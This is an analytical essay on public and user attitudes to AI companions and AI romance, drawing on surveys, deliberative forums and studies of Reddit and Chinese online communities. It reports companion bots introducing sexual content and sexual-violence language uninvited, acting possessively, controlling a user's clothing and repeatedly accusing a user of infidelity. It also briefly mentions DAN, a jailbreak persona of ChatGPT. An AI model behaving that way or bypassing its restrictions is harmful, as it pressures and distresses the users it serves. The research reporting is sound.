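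Teenagers use Character.AI to make up stories as well as to have relationships with characters. Pew didn't ask what they did on the site, so its figures don't measure how many have such relationships. The product has also changed since Pew finished its interviews on October 9, 2025. Character.AI announced that fall that it would end open-ended chats for minors.

Race accounts for some of the income gap. Faverio and Sidoti found that 16% of Black teenagers, 10% of Hispanic teenagers and 6% of White teenagers used Character.AI, and Black and Hispanic families have lower incomes on average. As an invented example, suppose that teenagers in poorer homes are 25% Black, 33% Hispanic and 42% White, while those in richer homes are 10%, 20% and 70%. If use depended only on race, 9.8% of teenagers in the poorer homes and 7.8% in the richer ones would use Character.AI, a gap of two points compared with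 the actual seven. Faverio and Sidoti didn't publish results for race and income together, which would show how much of the gap race explains.

Pew Research Center's *Demographic differences in how teens use and view AI* reports that 21% of Black teenagers had turned to chatbots for emotional support or advice, about twice the share of White or Hispanic teenagers. It gives income differences only for schoolwork. One in five teenagers in homes with incomes under $30,000 did all or most of their schoolwork with a chatbot's help, as did a similar share in homes with $30,000 to just under $75,000, compared with 7% in homes with $75,000 or more.

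### Why class might matter

Toscano and his colleague at the Institute for Family Studies blame the weakness of marriage in poor and working-class communities, which they call "an open wound that AI companies will exploit." An article from the Harvard Faculty of Arts and Sciences describes falling marriage rates among working-class Americans. Fortune (2026) reports that women with degrees who marry men without them disproportionately marry those with secure incomes, which leaves men with less secure incomes a worse choice of partners. The Institute for Family Studies' *How AI Will Harm Working-Class Families* (2025) cites research by the economist David Autor and colleagues showing that job losses raised the share of mothers who were unmarried.

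None of this fully explains the 2024 result, because Wang and Toscano asked only single people about AI romance. A shortage of partners would leave more working-class people single, but it would make poor singles more accepting than rich ones only if they also thought their prospects were worse. They may well think so, and the explanation correctly predicts that class should affect attitudes to AI partners more than attitudes to AI friends. It also predicts an especially wide gap for men without degrees, but Wang and Toscano didn't publish results broken down by both class and sex.

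Their opinion piece adds that people open to AI lovers were three times as likely as others to be "completely dissatisfied" with life. If the sample included 1,200 singles, about 84 were open to an AI partner, and even if one in six of those was completely dissatisfied, that would be only 14 people. Dissatisfaction could also have many causes besides being poor or alone.

A different explanation is that a chatbot is cheaper than a therapist. If cost mattered much, poorer companion users should take their feelings and problems to AI more often than richer users do. In Rainie and Husser's survey, they were barely more likely to discuss feelings and less likely to ask for personal advice. They were no more likely to use AI when lonely or depressed, although they were more likely to when the question was about loneliness alone. But respondents weren't asked whether they had wanted a therapist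 and couldn't afford one, and poorer and richer people may take the same problem to ChatGPT for different reasons.

For teenagers, the equivalent would be a shortage of adults with time to help. The schoolwork figures fit this, since a child may have nobody else to ask if the family can't pay for a tutor or both parents work in the evening. The figures also fit the simpler possibility that some teenagers rely on AI for everything. To test the idea, researchers would need to ask teenagers who else they could have talked to.

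Time online is easier to test, at least roughly. Teenagers in the poorest homes were much more likely than those in the richest group to be online almost constantly, and in the 2024 survey heavy internet users were more open to AI friends. Suppose that teenagers who are online almost constantly are three times as likely as others to use Character.AI. An overall rate of 9% would then mean rates of about 15% for constant users and 5% for the rest. With those rates, we would expect 10.4% of teenagers in the poorest homes and 8.5% in the richest group to use it, which leaves about six points of the eight-point gap unexplained. The true multiple may be higher than three, but time online is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

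Finally, professionals may reject AI romance in surveys because admitting to it could harm them more. A lawyer whose colleagues found out about an AI girlfriend might suffer more than a warehouse worker would. This could explain why graduates in 2024 were more likely to reject AI romance, while graduates in 2026 were about as likely as other people to have tried it. But the surveys were anonymous, and many graduates presumably meant what they said. Stigma may also be a minor reason for avoiding chatbots in general. Gottfried and colleagues found that fewer than one in five non-users gave fear of judgment as a reason. This is weak evidence against the stigma explanation, because someone who isn't ashamed of asking ChatGPT for a recipe could still be ashamed of a romance with it.

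The partner shortage seems the best candidate explanation for the class gap in attitudes to AI romance, mainly because it fits the lack of such a gap over AI friendship. It does little to explain why 13-year-olds in poorer homes use Character.AI.

### Politics

Among adults under 40 in 2024, 14% of liberals and 9% of conservatives were open to having an AI friend or already had one. Conservatives were more likely to be uncomfortable with the idea or against it, and slightly more likely to see AI in general as threatening or concerning (60%, compared with 55%).

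Polls of all adults in 2026 don't show that conservatives are especially hostile to AI. Gottfried and colleagues found that 49% of Republicans and 50% of Democrats used chatbots, and that more Democrats (43%) than Republicans (37%) expected AI to be bad for society. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which reports on two waves of a probability sample, has similar results. In the summer, 66% of Democrats and 57% of Republicans expected AI to be bad for children's safety online, and Democrats were much more likely to think the government had done too little to regulate AI. In the spring, the parties differed by six points on whether AI would harm mental health, which is within the margin of error.

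The surveys can't establish whether the parties have swapped positions since 2024, because Wang and Toscano compared liberals and conservatives under 40, whereas the 2026 polls compared parties across all ages. None of these 2026 questions was about relationships with AI, either, and someone who worries about children online may have no view on whether an adult should have an AI girlfriend.

Among the companion users in Rainie and Husser's survey, Republicans reported more attachment to AI than Democrats did. Of the Republican companion users, 43% felt emotionally connected to a chatbot and 49% thought of their interactions with AI as a kind of friendship, compared with 34% and 40% of the Democrats. Republicans were also more likely to prefer a conversation with AI to one with friends or family (15%, compared with 9%). Each gap is close to the limit of what chance could produce, but all three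 are in the same direction. The parties barely differed on romantic chat, at 8% of Republican companion users and 9% of Democratic ones.

These results don't necessarily conflict with the greater openness of young liberals. Conservatives might be less inclined to start using AI for company, and those who do may be unusually enthusiastic. This is a guess, because Rainie and Husser didn't publish the share of each party who were companion users. Among teenagers, 11% of Democrats and 8% of Republicans used Character.AI, a difference too small to support a conclusion. Party predicts whether someone will accept AI intimacy much less well than age does.

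### Religion is not the same as conservatism

In the 2024 survey, 49% of young adults who attended religious services at least two or three times a month saw AI as threatening or concerning, compared with 60% of those who seldom or never attended. This may be surprising, because conservative Americans are wary of AI and are more religious on average than liberal ones.

Because religion and conservatism go together, each partly hides the effect of the other. Suppose that religious young adults are 30 percentage points more likely than secular ones to be conservative, and that conservatives are 30 points more likely than liberals to be religious. Let *r* be the difference that attending services makes to a person's chance of being worried about AI, and *c* the difference that being conservative makes, both in percentage points. The observed gaps are then

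*r* + 0.3*c* = −11 (religious compared with secular)

*c* + 0.3*r* = 5 (conservative compared with liberal),

which gives *r* ≈ −14 and *c* ≈ 9. On these assumptions, both effects are larger than the raw gaps suggest. The 30 points are invented, but any positive overlap would push the results in the same direction.

That question was about AI in general. Wang and Toscano found no significant religious difference in openness to AI friends or in belief that AI could replace human romance. So conservatives' greater reluctance to have an AI friend probably doesn't come from going to church. They didn't break down attitudes to AI romance itself by religion, and sexual morality might matter more there.

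Barna Group, a research firm that studies American Christianity, surveyed 1,514 adults online in November 2025. According to Acts Social, 30% agreed that spiritual advice from AI was as trustworthy as a pastor's, and practicing Christians were more likely to agree than non-practicing Christians or non-Christians. If agreement mostly reflected a low opinion of pastors, practicing Christians would probably be less likely to agree. Barna carried out the research with Gloo, a technology company that serves churches and has an interest in Christians accepting AI. The survey used quotas rather than random selection to choose its sample.

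*In God We Trust In AI We Ask* (Zheng et al., 2026) suggests why religion might make some people receptive. Religious life encourages humility and openness to wisdom from outside oneself, and involves attributing human qualities and intentions to things that aren't human. If that habit extends to chatbots, believers may find it easier to feel that a chatbot understands them. In Banks and Li's experiment, people who already thought AI could feel also saw more potential for closeness with it. But asking for guidance is very different from romance, and a believer could think a chatbot wise and still consider sexual conversations with it sinful.

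Zheng et al. contrast this receptiveness with the resistance of religious institutions, citing Pope Leo XIV as an example. Haak's article in the Baptist Courier, *What the Church Needs to Know About Teens Turning to AI Companions*, presents teenagers' friendships with AI as something churches need to know about. The article is one writer's view, not a denomination's official position, and neither example shows what ordinary churchgoers think.

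The American public as a whole sees little place for AI in faith or love. The Church Times' *Most Americans in survey reject AI in matters of heart and soul* (2025) reported on a Pew survey of about 5,000 Americans in which 73% wanted AI kept out of religious advice altogether, and most also rejected a role for it in personal relationships. This is compatible with Barna's 30%, because Pew asked what AI should do, while Barna asked how far people would trust its advice compared with a pastor's.

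### Who would bear the cost of restrictions

Restrictions on companion products will affect poorer people more if they use those products more, but the evidence that poorer adults do so is weak. Adults with and without a degree use companion products at about the same rate, so a ban would probably affect similar shares of both groups, although it might matter more to people who have nobody else to talk to.

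Restrictions on teenagers would have a more uneven effect. The overall rates of ChatGPT use and of constant internet use in Faverio and Sidoti's data both imply that about 30% of the teenagers lived in homes with incomes below $75,000. With 14% of these teenagers and 7% of richer ones using Character.AI, every 100 teenagers would include 4.2 users from the poorer homes and 4.9 from the richer ones. The poorer homes would therefore account for about 46% of the teenage users whom a ban would exclude.

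Whether that is unfair depends on how the products affect their users. If they harm teenagers, as the families suing Character.AI alleged, a ban would protect teenagers in poorer homes the most. If they mostly offer amusement and a bit of comfort, those teenagers would lose the most from a ban, and their parents would be less able to pay for a replacement. The income figures don't show which is true, only that wrongly banning the products or wrongly allowing them would disproportionately hurt poorer families.

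A paid age check would work differently, because adults would have to pay as well. A $5 fee is four times as large a share of a $25,000 income as of a $100,000 one, but it is tiny in both cases. The form of the check could matter more than the price. If a company accepted only credit cards as proof of age, adults without one would lose access however low the fee was, while subscribers who already paid by card might hardly notice the rule.

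## Differences between countries

Indonesians are far more hopeful about AI companions than Britons are. The YouGov survey of six economies asked people whether "AI intimacy companions" would improve human connection and sexual wellness in the next decade. Dawn reports that 50% thought so in Indonesia, 34% in Hong Kong, 24% in Japan, 20% in the United States, 15% in Germany and 9% in Britain.

YouGov called this "a profound ideological split between Western and Asian markets". The three Asian economies did rank highest, which would happen only one time in 20 if the order were random, but the sizes of the gaps fit a regional split much less well. Japan is 4 points above the United States but 26 below Indonesia, and the United States is closer to Japan than to Britain, which is 11 points away. Without Indonesia, the gap between the Asian and Western averages would fall from 21 points to 14.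 If YouGov interviewed about 1,650 people in each economy, the gap between Japan and the United States is only just larger than chance would usually produce.

All these answers are forecasts, which don't show whether people approve.

### A thousand people from 70 countries

The Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, asked more directly about approval. Its Global Dialogues surveyed about 1,000 people in some 70 countries every two months in 2025. The project's *How the World Lives with AI* reports that 54% found AI companions acceptable for lonely people, 17% found AI romantic partners acceptable, and 11% would consider an AI romance themselves. According to Agnew, the project's research director, that 11% would consider one if AI became "advanced enough". The drop from 54% to 17% could reflect the kind of relationship, the mention of loneliness, or both, because the questions differed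 in both respects.

Banks (2025) reports in *How the Collective Intelligence Project is democratizing AI development* that the project recruits participants through Prolific, the opt-in panel that Eriksson and colleagues also used. Prolific groups countries into regions and gives each region a share of the places equal to its share of the world's population. Where it has plenty of members, it also sets quotas by sex and country. In other regions, places go to whoever signs up first, so a single country may fill most of them. Participants spend about half an hour on an online platform, where they answer questions and vote on one another's comments in seven languages.

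This method leaves small regions with very few participants. Central Asia has about 1% of the world's population, which would give it about ten places in a round of 1,000. Central America, counting Mexico, has a little over 2%, or about 22 places. In the project's most striking result, agreement with a statement about AI's effect on personal relationships ranged from 13% in Central Asia to 88% in Central America, according to the Collective Intelligence Project's *People are relying on AI for emotional support*. The article doesn't give the statement, so it isn't clear which region was more hopeful.

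With samples this small, a few people can change the percentages greatly. In a sample of eight, one person is 13% and seven are 88%. If exactly half the people in every region agreed, a sample of ten would still show 20% or less, or 80% or more, about one time in nine. The project also picked its most divisive question and compared the two regions with the most extreme results. Central Asians and Central Americans may well disagree, but the 75-point gap is not a reliable measure of how much. The project nevertheless concluded that the variation "proves that top-down, universal AI governance will fail".

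The worldwide figures rest on more people, but they are less precise than a sample of 1,000 suggests. Hadfield (2026), in *The Global Representativeness Index*, audited the surveys from within the organization. The cause is weighting, which makes the result depend heavily on a few people. If *q* is a group's share of the population and *p* is its share of the sample, then

effective sample size = number of people ÷ sum of (*q*² ÷ *p*) over all groups.

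If rural people make up half the population but only a tenth of a sample of 1,000, weighting the sample to match the population divides its effective size by 0.5² ÷ 0.1 + 0.5² ÷ 0.9 = 2.78. The weighted sample is then only as precise as a random sample of 360. Hadfield balanced the Global Dialogues by country, sex and age, and adjusted further for groups with no participants. This made an average round of 1,075 people only as precise as a random sample of 189. Balancing by country and urban or rural residence instead reduced the equivalent sample to about 96, because online surveys reach so few rural people. With 189 people, the margin of error on the 17% who accept AI romance is about 5 percentage points instead of 2.

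The volunteers also seem to be unusually heavy users of AI. In the Global Dialogues, 15% used AI for emotional support every day and 67% did so at least monthly. In Pew's random sample of American adults, 10% used chatbots for emotional support at all. Some of this gap may come from question wording or differences between countries, but much of it probably comes from who is on the panel. Since people with more experience of AI tend to accept it more, the 17% and the 11% are probably too high for the world's adults.

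### Four countries that discussed it first

In October 2023, Meta and Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab held a weekend of online discussion to give people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States time to think about questions like these. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) reports on the discussions.

The 1,545 participants received arguments for and against proposals about how chatbots should behave. They debated these in small video groups, questioned panels of experts, and rated each proposal from 0 to 10 before and after. A control group of 1,108 people answered both surveys but did not join the discussions.

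| | Brazil | Germany | Spain | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thought AI had a positive impact, before discussion | 77.6% | 56.4% | 65.8% | 49.8% |
| Would let informed users do anything with chatbots, "including romantic relationships", before discussion | 37.6% | 25.7% | 30.1% | 37.1% |
| The same, after discussion | 37.7% | 37.2% | 37.2% | 36.6% |
| Opposed to this, after discussion | 45.7% | 50.5% | 47.4% | 42.6% |
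| Wanted chatbots trained to offer friendly companionship only, after discussion | 78.2% | 77.8% | 76.6% | 72.8% |
| Would let users interact with chatbots in any way "within legal bounds", informed or not, after discussion | 63.7% | 47.3% | 47.5% | 41.8% |

After discussion, support for letting people have AI romances was almost identical in the four countries, at about 37%. Opinion varied much more within countries. Support was about 20 points higher among American men than American women, and in Spain the gap between the sexes was 12 points after discussion.

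Mentioning romance seems to have reduced support. In Brazil, 63.7% of participants would let users do anything legal with a chatbot, which would include romance, but only 37.7% supported the proposal that mentioned romance. At least 26% therefore supported the general freedom but not this use of it.

Chang and colleagues measured whether discussion changed people's minds by subtracting the change in the control group's average rating from the change in the participants' average. On romance, the result was −0.35 points in Brazil, −0.08 in Spain and +0.11 in the United States, all small enough to be due to chance. In Germany it was +0.60, which was statistically significant. German participants also became less keen on limiting chatbots to friendly companionship.

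Even the German shift is doubtful. The German participants started at 3.77, more than a point below the German control group's 4.83, and finished at 4.31, still below the control group's 4.76. If their first answers were unusually negative by chance, some of the rise would have happened without any discussion. The share of Germans opposed hardly changed (from 50.2% to 50.5%), and support grew because fewer people were undecided.

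Chang and colleagues exaggerate when they call the participants "highly representative". YouGov interviewed 16,344 members of its opt-in panels, and 9% of them took part in the discussions. Of the American participants, 59.5% had already used ChatGPT or something similar in 2023, whereas Pew found that 49% of American adults used chatbots in 2026. Meta, which chose the four countries, also sells chatbots. But the control group came from the same pool of interested people, so the finding that a weekend of discussion changed few opinions on romance with AI is more reliable than the percentages of people who held each opinion.

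### Religion

One common explanation for Asian acceptance is animism, the belief that objects can have spirits. *Different models of anthropomorphism across cultures and ontological limits in current frameworks* describes the idea that East Asia's animist history makes people there more inclined to believe that robots have a mental life.

The psychologists Folk, Wu and Heine found that students with an East Asian background expected to enjoy talking to a chatbot more than students with a European background did, and were more approving of someone else bonding with one (abstract reprinted in New Savanna's *There is cultural variability in attitudes toward chatbots*, 2025). The researchers link the difference to how readily people see human qualities in machines. PsyPost's *East Asians more open to chatbot companionship than Westerners* reports that greater exposure to chatbots in East Asia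 didn't fully account for the difference, but notes that the students were judging imaginary situations.

The country figures fit the animism explanation less well. Japan, with its Shinto tradition, is the usual example of an animist culture, yet Japanese respondents were half as likely as Indonesians, most of whom are Muslim, to expect benefits from AI companions. Agnew reports that people in Arabic-speaking regions flatly rejected the idea that AI could be conscious, while Southern Europeans were more open to it, and suggests that religion may play a part. But Indonesians were the most likely to expect benefits, which would be surprising if Islam led people to reject AI companions. They may think that a companion can be useful without being conscious.

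### Optimism about technology

General enthusiasm for AI explains Indonesia's result better. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) places Southeast Asian countries among the most optimistic about AI. In a YouGov study covered by Marketing-Interactive's *Indonesians twice as likely to interact with AI influencers than global average*, nearly 50% of Indonesians were willing to engage with AI-generated influencers, compared with 23% globally. The ratio is about the same for AI companions, at 50% in Indonesia and an average of 25% across the six economies, so Indonesians may be no keener on AI companions than on other new uses of AI.

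The experiment in *CompanionSim* found a similar pattern. Before the chatbots showed any companion-like behavior, ratings of them varied a lot between the four countries, and Nigerians found them more likable and more human than Americans did. But when a chatbot began to behave like a companion, people in all four countries reacted in much the same way. Early adopters of new technology also gave higher ratings.

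People who expect AI to change relationships do not necessarily welcome the change. The Star's *More than 50% surveyed in Germany believe AI will change social life* (2026) describes a poll in which 54% of Germans expected AI to change friendships and relationships fundamentally within ten years, and even more thought the change would not be for the better.

Optimism about AI also does little to explain what people would allow others to do with it. In the Stanford forum, Brazilians were 28 points more likely than Americans to think AI had a positive impact, yet the two groups were equally likely to support letting people have AI romances, both before and after discussion. The forum included no Asian country, so it can't rule out that Indonesians are more permissive as well as more hopeful. Still, the YouGov forecasts don't show which countries are more tolerant.

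### Age and translation

Indonesia's younger population can explain only a little of its lead. Suppose that 36% of under-35s and 18% of older adults in every country expected benefits, and that under-35s made up 40% of adults in Indonesia and 20% in Japan. The national figures would then be 25% and 22%, a gap of less than 4 points, while the actual gap was 26 points. Hong Kong's figure was nearly four times Britain's, even though its population is much older.

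The effect of age also differs between countries. Before discussion in the Stanford forum, Americans under 45 were far more willing than older Americans to permit AI romance. In Spain, 18- to 24-year-olds became less supportive after discussion, while older people became more supportive.

Translation is harder to rule out as an explanation. "Intimacy" can mean closeness or sex in English, and a translator may have to choose between them. Gallup had a similar problem preparing a survey for more than 140 countries. Lau and Nugroho describe test interviews with 48 people in Colombia, India, South Africa and Britain in *How Gallup Developed Global Survey Questions About AI*. An abstract definition of AI confused people, and most took "AI" to mean chatbots, so Gallup decided to name particular tools, with different examples for each country. YouGov used the broad category of "companions", so people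 in Jakarta and London could have pictured different products.

People in some countries may also agree more readily with whatever a survey proposes. The Stanford forum allows a rough test of this because two of its proposals seem to conflict. One would limit chatbots to friendly companionship, and the other would let users do anything legal with them. Adding the percentages who supported each proposal and subtracting 100 shows that at least 42% of participants in Brazil must have supported both, compared with 25% in Germany, 24% in Spain and 15% in the United States. Someone could consistently support both, for example by wanting companies to discourage romance without forbidding users to pursue it. But Brazil's high figure is a reason to be cautious about any ranking of countries based on how many people agree with a proposal.

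### What acceptance looks like in Japan and China

Younger adults in Japan are more open to AI intimacy than the national figure suggests. Over a third believed that AI dolls could provide a sense of love, while a smaller share disagreed. Probably more than a quarter took neither side. Those who believed a doll could make someone feel loved would not necessarily want one themselves or be pleased if their son had one.

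Research on China includes interviews as well as surveys. For *'My Dataset of Love'*, Wang, Pang and Hui (2025) collected 1,766 posts and 60,925 comments about AI romance from rednote (Xiaohongshu) and interviewed 23 people, 12 of them in relationships with AI. One participant, L3, had been with her AI partner, Warm, for six months. She believed he had a soul that survived changes of model, and called him "my soulmate compared to my husband".

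The best-known couple on the platform were an influencer named Lisa and DAN, a version of ChatGPT that users create with prompts meant to bypass OpenAI's restrictions. Lisa introduced DAN to her mother, who praised him for looking after her daughter. Her account reached 933,000 followers, many of whom may have followed out of curiosity. The posts also caused public worry about such relationships.

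*The Real Her?* (2025) draws on interviews with 14 Chinese women who considered themselves in romantic or intimate relationships with AI. They gave their companions roles ranging from mentor to lover, and valued their steadiness and constant availability. They accepted them as partners even though they found them emotionally shallow, and the researchers concluded that AI could not fully replace human relationships.

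Despite this private acceptance, Chinese officials are uneasy about AI intimacy. OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT in mainland China when Lisa's posts went viral in 2024, so people there needed a workaround to open it. The Chinese government has since moved to regulate chatbots that form emotional bonds with users.

Wang and colleagues write that people confided in AI partners "without social stigma". This probably means that people could talk to a chatbot without being judged, though it could also mean that Chinese society accepts these relationships. L3, for example, could say anything to Warm, whatever her husband or neighbors would have thought. The posts can't show how common a reaction like Lisa's mother's is, because people whose families were horrified had less reason to write about it.

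## What users and online communities accept

People who post online about an AI partner get approval or ridicule from strangers. The forums where they gather have developed their own rules and accept AI romance, which most of the public rejects. But members disagree about fidelity, violent roleplay and whether the AI is conscious, and some are stricter on these points than an outsider might expect.

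### What people post about

Three studies have counted what people write in these forums. *My Boyfriend is AI*, an MIT study, covers the most popular posts on r/MyBoyfriendIsAI. In *Technically Love*, Chang, Huh-Yoo and Razi (2026) traced eight years of posts about AI romance across Reddit. In *Me and My Bot*, Fabes (2026) counted how many posts in companion forums are about the writer's own bot.

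| | *My Boyfriend is AI* | Chang and colleagues | Fabes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Communities | 1 | 24 | 8 |
| Posts analyzed | 1,506 | 3,292 | 5,504 |
| Dates of posts | December 2024 to August 2025 | July 2017 to August 2025 | Any date up to July 2026 |
| Selection | Highest-ranked posts | Posts whose writers disclosed an AI romance | Posts containing any of 21 phrases, such as "my AI" or "soulmate" |
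| Sorting into topics | Software grouped the posts and a language model named the groups | Software grouped the posts and three people named the groups | Three language models voted on each post |

On r/MyBoyfriendIsAI, the largest of six themes was pictures of human-AI couples, at 20% of posts. Another 17% were about dating and romance, and 16% introduced a partner. Romance was much less common in the posts Chang and colleagues studied. There, 6% were mainly about intimate relationships, while 31% were about technical problems, 26% about company rules such as filters on sexual content, 20% about unwanted behavior by bots, and 17% about the effects on people's lives.

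Much of the difference comes from the choice of forums. Chang and colleagues took 94% of the posts they analyzed from five forums about Replika and Character.AI, and people often visit a product's forum because something has gone wrong with the product. r/MyBoyfriendIsAI, by contrast, is for people who want to talk about their relationships with AI.

The 6% also understates how much of the discussion is about love, because each post could belong to only one group. Chang and colleagues illustrate technical issues with a post from someone who wrote that they had a wife on Replika, that she had their heart, and that they wanted to make her less repetitive.

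Fabes found that 45% of posts were about the writer's own bot, and the rest were about other people's bots or bots in general. The search phrases favored posts about personal relationships, so the share among all posts in these forums is probably lower. The figure is also imprecise, because all three language models agreed on this question for only 60% of posts.

Among posts about other bots or bots in general, 85% contained no emotional language from the writer, compared with 33% of posts about the writer's own bot. When the relationship was the main topic, 37% of posts were positive, 26% mixed and 18% negative. Fabes argues that people who were only performing happiness for an audience would leave out their doubts. That is reasonable, but some people may express doubts to get reassurance. On r/MyBoyfriendIsAI, 29% of the top posts sought the community's validation.

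Chang and colleagues found that discussion shifted over the years from happy relationships toward company rules, technical faults and consequences for people's lives. The shift doesn't show that users became disillusioned, because 91% of the writers posted only once. The mix of forums also changed, from seven posts, all on r/replika, in 2017 to posts on 15 forums in 2024. Complaining about the rules is also different from disapproving of the relationship, since someone angry that a filter blocked a kiss with an AI girlfriend has probably already accepted having one.

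### How a private habit becomes a norm

Norms depend on people expecting things of one another, and someone alone with a chatbot has nobody to set those expectations. One Reddit user quoted by Chang and colleagues had fallen in love with a Replika, wondered whether that was wrong, searched Google and ended up in tears. Zhang and Xie (2026), in *The fragility of AI companionship*, call this problem "normative uncertainty". Their 25 interviewees, recruited through Chinese social media, had close relationships with chatbots. Many couldn't tell whether their feelings were healthy or socially acceptable, and most had no clear idea what future the relationship should have.

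Such a person may then discover that others do the same thing. Few top posts on r/MyBoyfriendIsAI explained how the writer had found the group, but among those that did, the most common route was a link from elsewhere on Reddit, often a hostile one. One member arrived through "a hateful post on r/ChatGPT" and was shocked and relieved to find similar people.

Newcomers often read for a long time before posting, and their introductions tend to follow a pattern. They give the companion's name, describe its personality and explain how the relationship began. Many stress that they weren't looking for an AI partner, and some add that they have friends, a family and a job. Someone who has read dozens of these introductions will have learned that the community finds a relationship more respectable if it began by accident. The finding that more members fell into their relationships than sought them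 out may well be true, but it calls for caution because members have a reason to tell the story that way.

The community also gives its members terms such as "porting", which means moving a companion from one company's model to another, and "anchor words", which members use to bring back its personality. One member recommended saving a companion's "voice DNA", a description of its style that users can add to the chatbot's settings. These terms imply that the companion is someone who can survive a change of product.

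Moderators turn some of these expectations into written rules. r/MyBoyfriendIsAI admits only adults, bans political discussion and AI personas depicted as minors, and asks members to report offensive posts instead of confronting the writer. Outside designated threads, posts must be at least 95% human-written.

Attacks from outsiders give members something to defend together. When a stranger asked one member whether they were insane for wanting to marry a robot, the member turned the insult into a celebratory picture and posted it. Others argued that bullying isolated people only isolates them further. About 11% of the top posts called for wider acceptance, and 19% offered support to other members. Lee and colleagues scored the emotional tone of the forum's discussions and found that posts about outsiders were more negative, agitated and assertive than average.

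Experienced members may also discourage behavior they think unhealthy. One woman interviewed by Pang and colleagues, who had both a husband and an AI partner, contacted other women who seemed too closed off with their AI partners and advised them on managing their emotions. Such advice can give people an outside view that an agreeable chatbot may not. Public warnings are rarer, making up about 2% of the top posts on r/MyBoyfriendIsAI.

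No study followed the same people through all these steps, so the sequence is a reconstruction from several communities, some American and some Chinese. People can also skip steps. Someone who sees a video about an AI boyfriend before trying one already knows the vocabulary and has some idea of what others think.

### "Accept, Yet Not Accepted"

Pang and colleagues' 30 interviewees said that AI romance was increasingly visible and that their online community supported it, but they still hid their own relationships from family and friends for fear of seeming delusional or emotionally deficient. Several were relieved that they didn't have to defend their relationships to the interviewers. They said they would have withheld the more intimate details from researchers who seemed skeptical.

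Some of the women defended AI romance as a continuation of otome games, a well-established hobby in East Asia in which fictional men court a female player. The comparison makes the relationship seem less strange, but it also understates what is new, since the men in the older games can't hold an open-ended conversation. One person Wang and colleagues interviewed thought acceptance would grow if the social consensus shifted. The posts they collected were still polarized over whether such relationships were desirable and whether an AI's love could be authentic.

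Some people hide their relationships with AI. Lee and colleagues interviewed someone who let their adult children believe the AI was for business. In *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (2025), another interviewee said that most people they had tried to introduce to chatbots reacted negatively. The researchers found that such stigma could make people reach out to others less.

*Intimacy as Service, Harm as Externality* (Eom, Renner and Chinn, 2026) draws on interviews with 20 long-term users recruited through Reddit communities. One was a therapist whose own support group called them "double-crazy". Another, who had plenty of healthy relationships, resented the assumption that people with AI companions can't get along with humans. A third was careful about sharing things an AI had told them, "especially in queer and progressive circles." This is surprising, because polls show that young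 liberals are more open to AI friends than young conservatives are. But people in those circles may object to AI in general, whatever it is used for.

Some spouses are more accepting. Five of the 13 people Lee and colleagues interviewed said they had human partners, and four of those partners knew about the AI. One wife liked how happy it made her spouse. A husband had once asked for the AI relationship to stop, and his spouse replied that it took nothing away from him. This openness is probably unusual, because people hiding an AI partner from a spouse have good reason to avoid an hour-long interview about it.

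### Mockery and threats

None of these studies questioned the people who mock users of AI companions, so what we know about hostile groups comes from their targets. One person interviewed by Eom and colleagues posted a screenshot of a conversation with their companion and deleted it within two hours because of the abuse. Strangers called them psychotic. The interviewee also reported threats of death and rape, and threats to "dox" them (publish their private details). Someone doxed a woman in their group on the chat platform Discord, and she received harassing letters in the mail.

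The same participant thought that the attackers were uncomfortable with neurodivergent women being openly sexual and that they made up other reasons afterwards. That could be true of some of them, but it is a target's guess about strangers' motives. The attackers are also poor evidence of what the wider public thinks, because most Americans who disapprove of AI romance presumably never write to anyone who has an AI partner.

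The people Lee and colleagues interviewed tended to prefer private or invitation-only forums after their relationships began to attract public interest, because visible posts drew trolls. These forums protect members but give researchers a less complete view of the community.

Eom and colleagues argue that stigma makes people more dependent on their AI companions and on fellow users, because they can't talk openly with anyone else who might help them judge the relationship. This is plausible, but interviews with 20 people can't establish it. Researchers would need to compare people who had been ridiculed with similar people who hadn't. One member of r/MyBoyfriendIsAI wrote that harassment was also driving people out of the group, though those who leave may keep using their companions.

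### Disputes about fidelity

Pollsters usually ask whether an AI lover counts as cheating on a human partner, but people who have AI lovers also ask whether a human partner would be cheating on the AI. Pang and colleagues interviewed 30 people. Eight thought that human and AI partners could coexist, and one said her relationship with her human partner had improved because the AI relieved her stress. Others insisted on exclusivity. One thought that having both would disrespect the AI and their own feelings, and said that if they met someone in real life, they would tell the AI honestly and end their relationship with it.

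The AI's loyalty can also become an issue. Zhang and Xie interviewed a woman who was role-playing a date when another character approached, and her AI partner chatted with that character happily and at length. She was hurt because she expected a partner to be committed. When a reply surprised her, she would generally ask the AI why it had written it, work out whether her settings were to blame, and adjust them.

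AI companions sometimes accuse users of being unfaithful. In *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, a young woman described one that did this and made her explain herself over and over.

Zhang and Xie conclude that there are no settled rules about loyalty, and the disagreements among these interviewees support that conclusion. The interviewees mostly agree that the question of loyalty is worth asking. Someone who considers an AI partner a toy would have no reason to break up with it before dating a human.

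### Sex, violence and consent

Few posts are mainly about sex. Among the 970 posts that Fabes classed as mainly about the writer's relationship with a bot, companionship and romance each made up about 46%, and sexual roleplay less than 8%. These figures may understate how common sex is in the relationships, because each post could have only one main topic, some forums restrict explicit material, and sexual discussion may go elsewhere. Fabes did not search r/CharacterAI_NSFW, a forum whose name signals adult content and one of the five largest sources for Chang and colleagues.

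Many people object when a bot brings up sex uninvited. One participant in the study by Eom and colleagues used a companion from the app Nomi mainly to work through their emotions, until it began introducing a sexual fetish. They tried customer support and tricks from Reddit, then deleted it after two or three weeks. Another participant reported nightmares after companions began using language about sexual violence without warning.

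Possessiveness, which Ayrin had requested from Leo, shows how hard it can be to say what behavior is acceptable in a companion. A Reddit user who had made "possessive" one of a character's traits was alarmed when he wouldn't let the user's own character leave his house, and asked how to make him "healthily possessive". In *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, a companion told a young woman not to wear a dress she had chosen for a party. Both users seem to have wanted some of the drama of a jealous boyfriend without the control.

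Members also judge one another. Some posts collected by Chang and colleagues condemned users for sexual or violent roleplay, and the researchers call this the most prominent conflict in Reddit's AI romance communities. In rare cases people admitted to simulated violence, and one asked for the best way to torture a bot. The condemnations were too few to show what most members think, but they do show that someone can accept AI romance without accepting everything people do with a chatbot.

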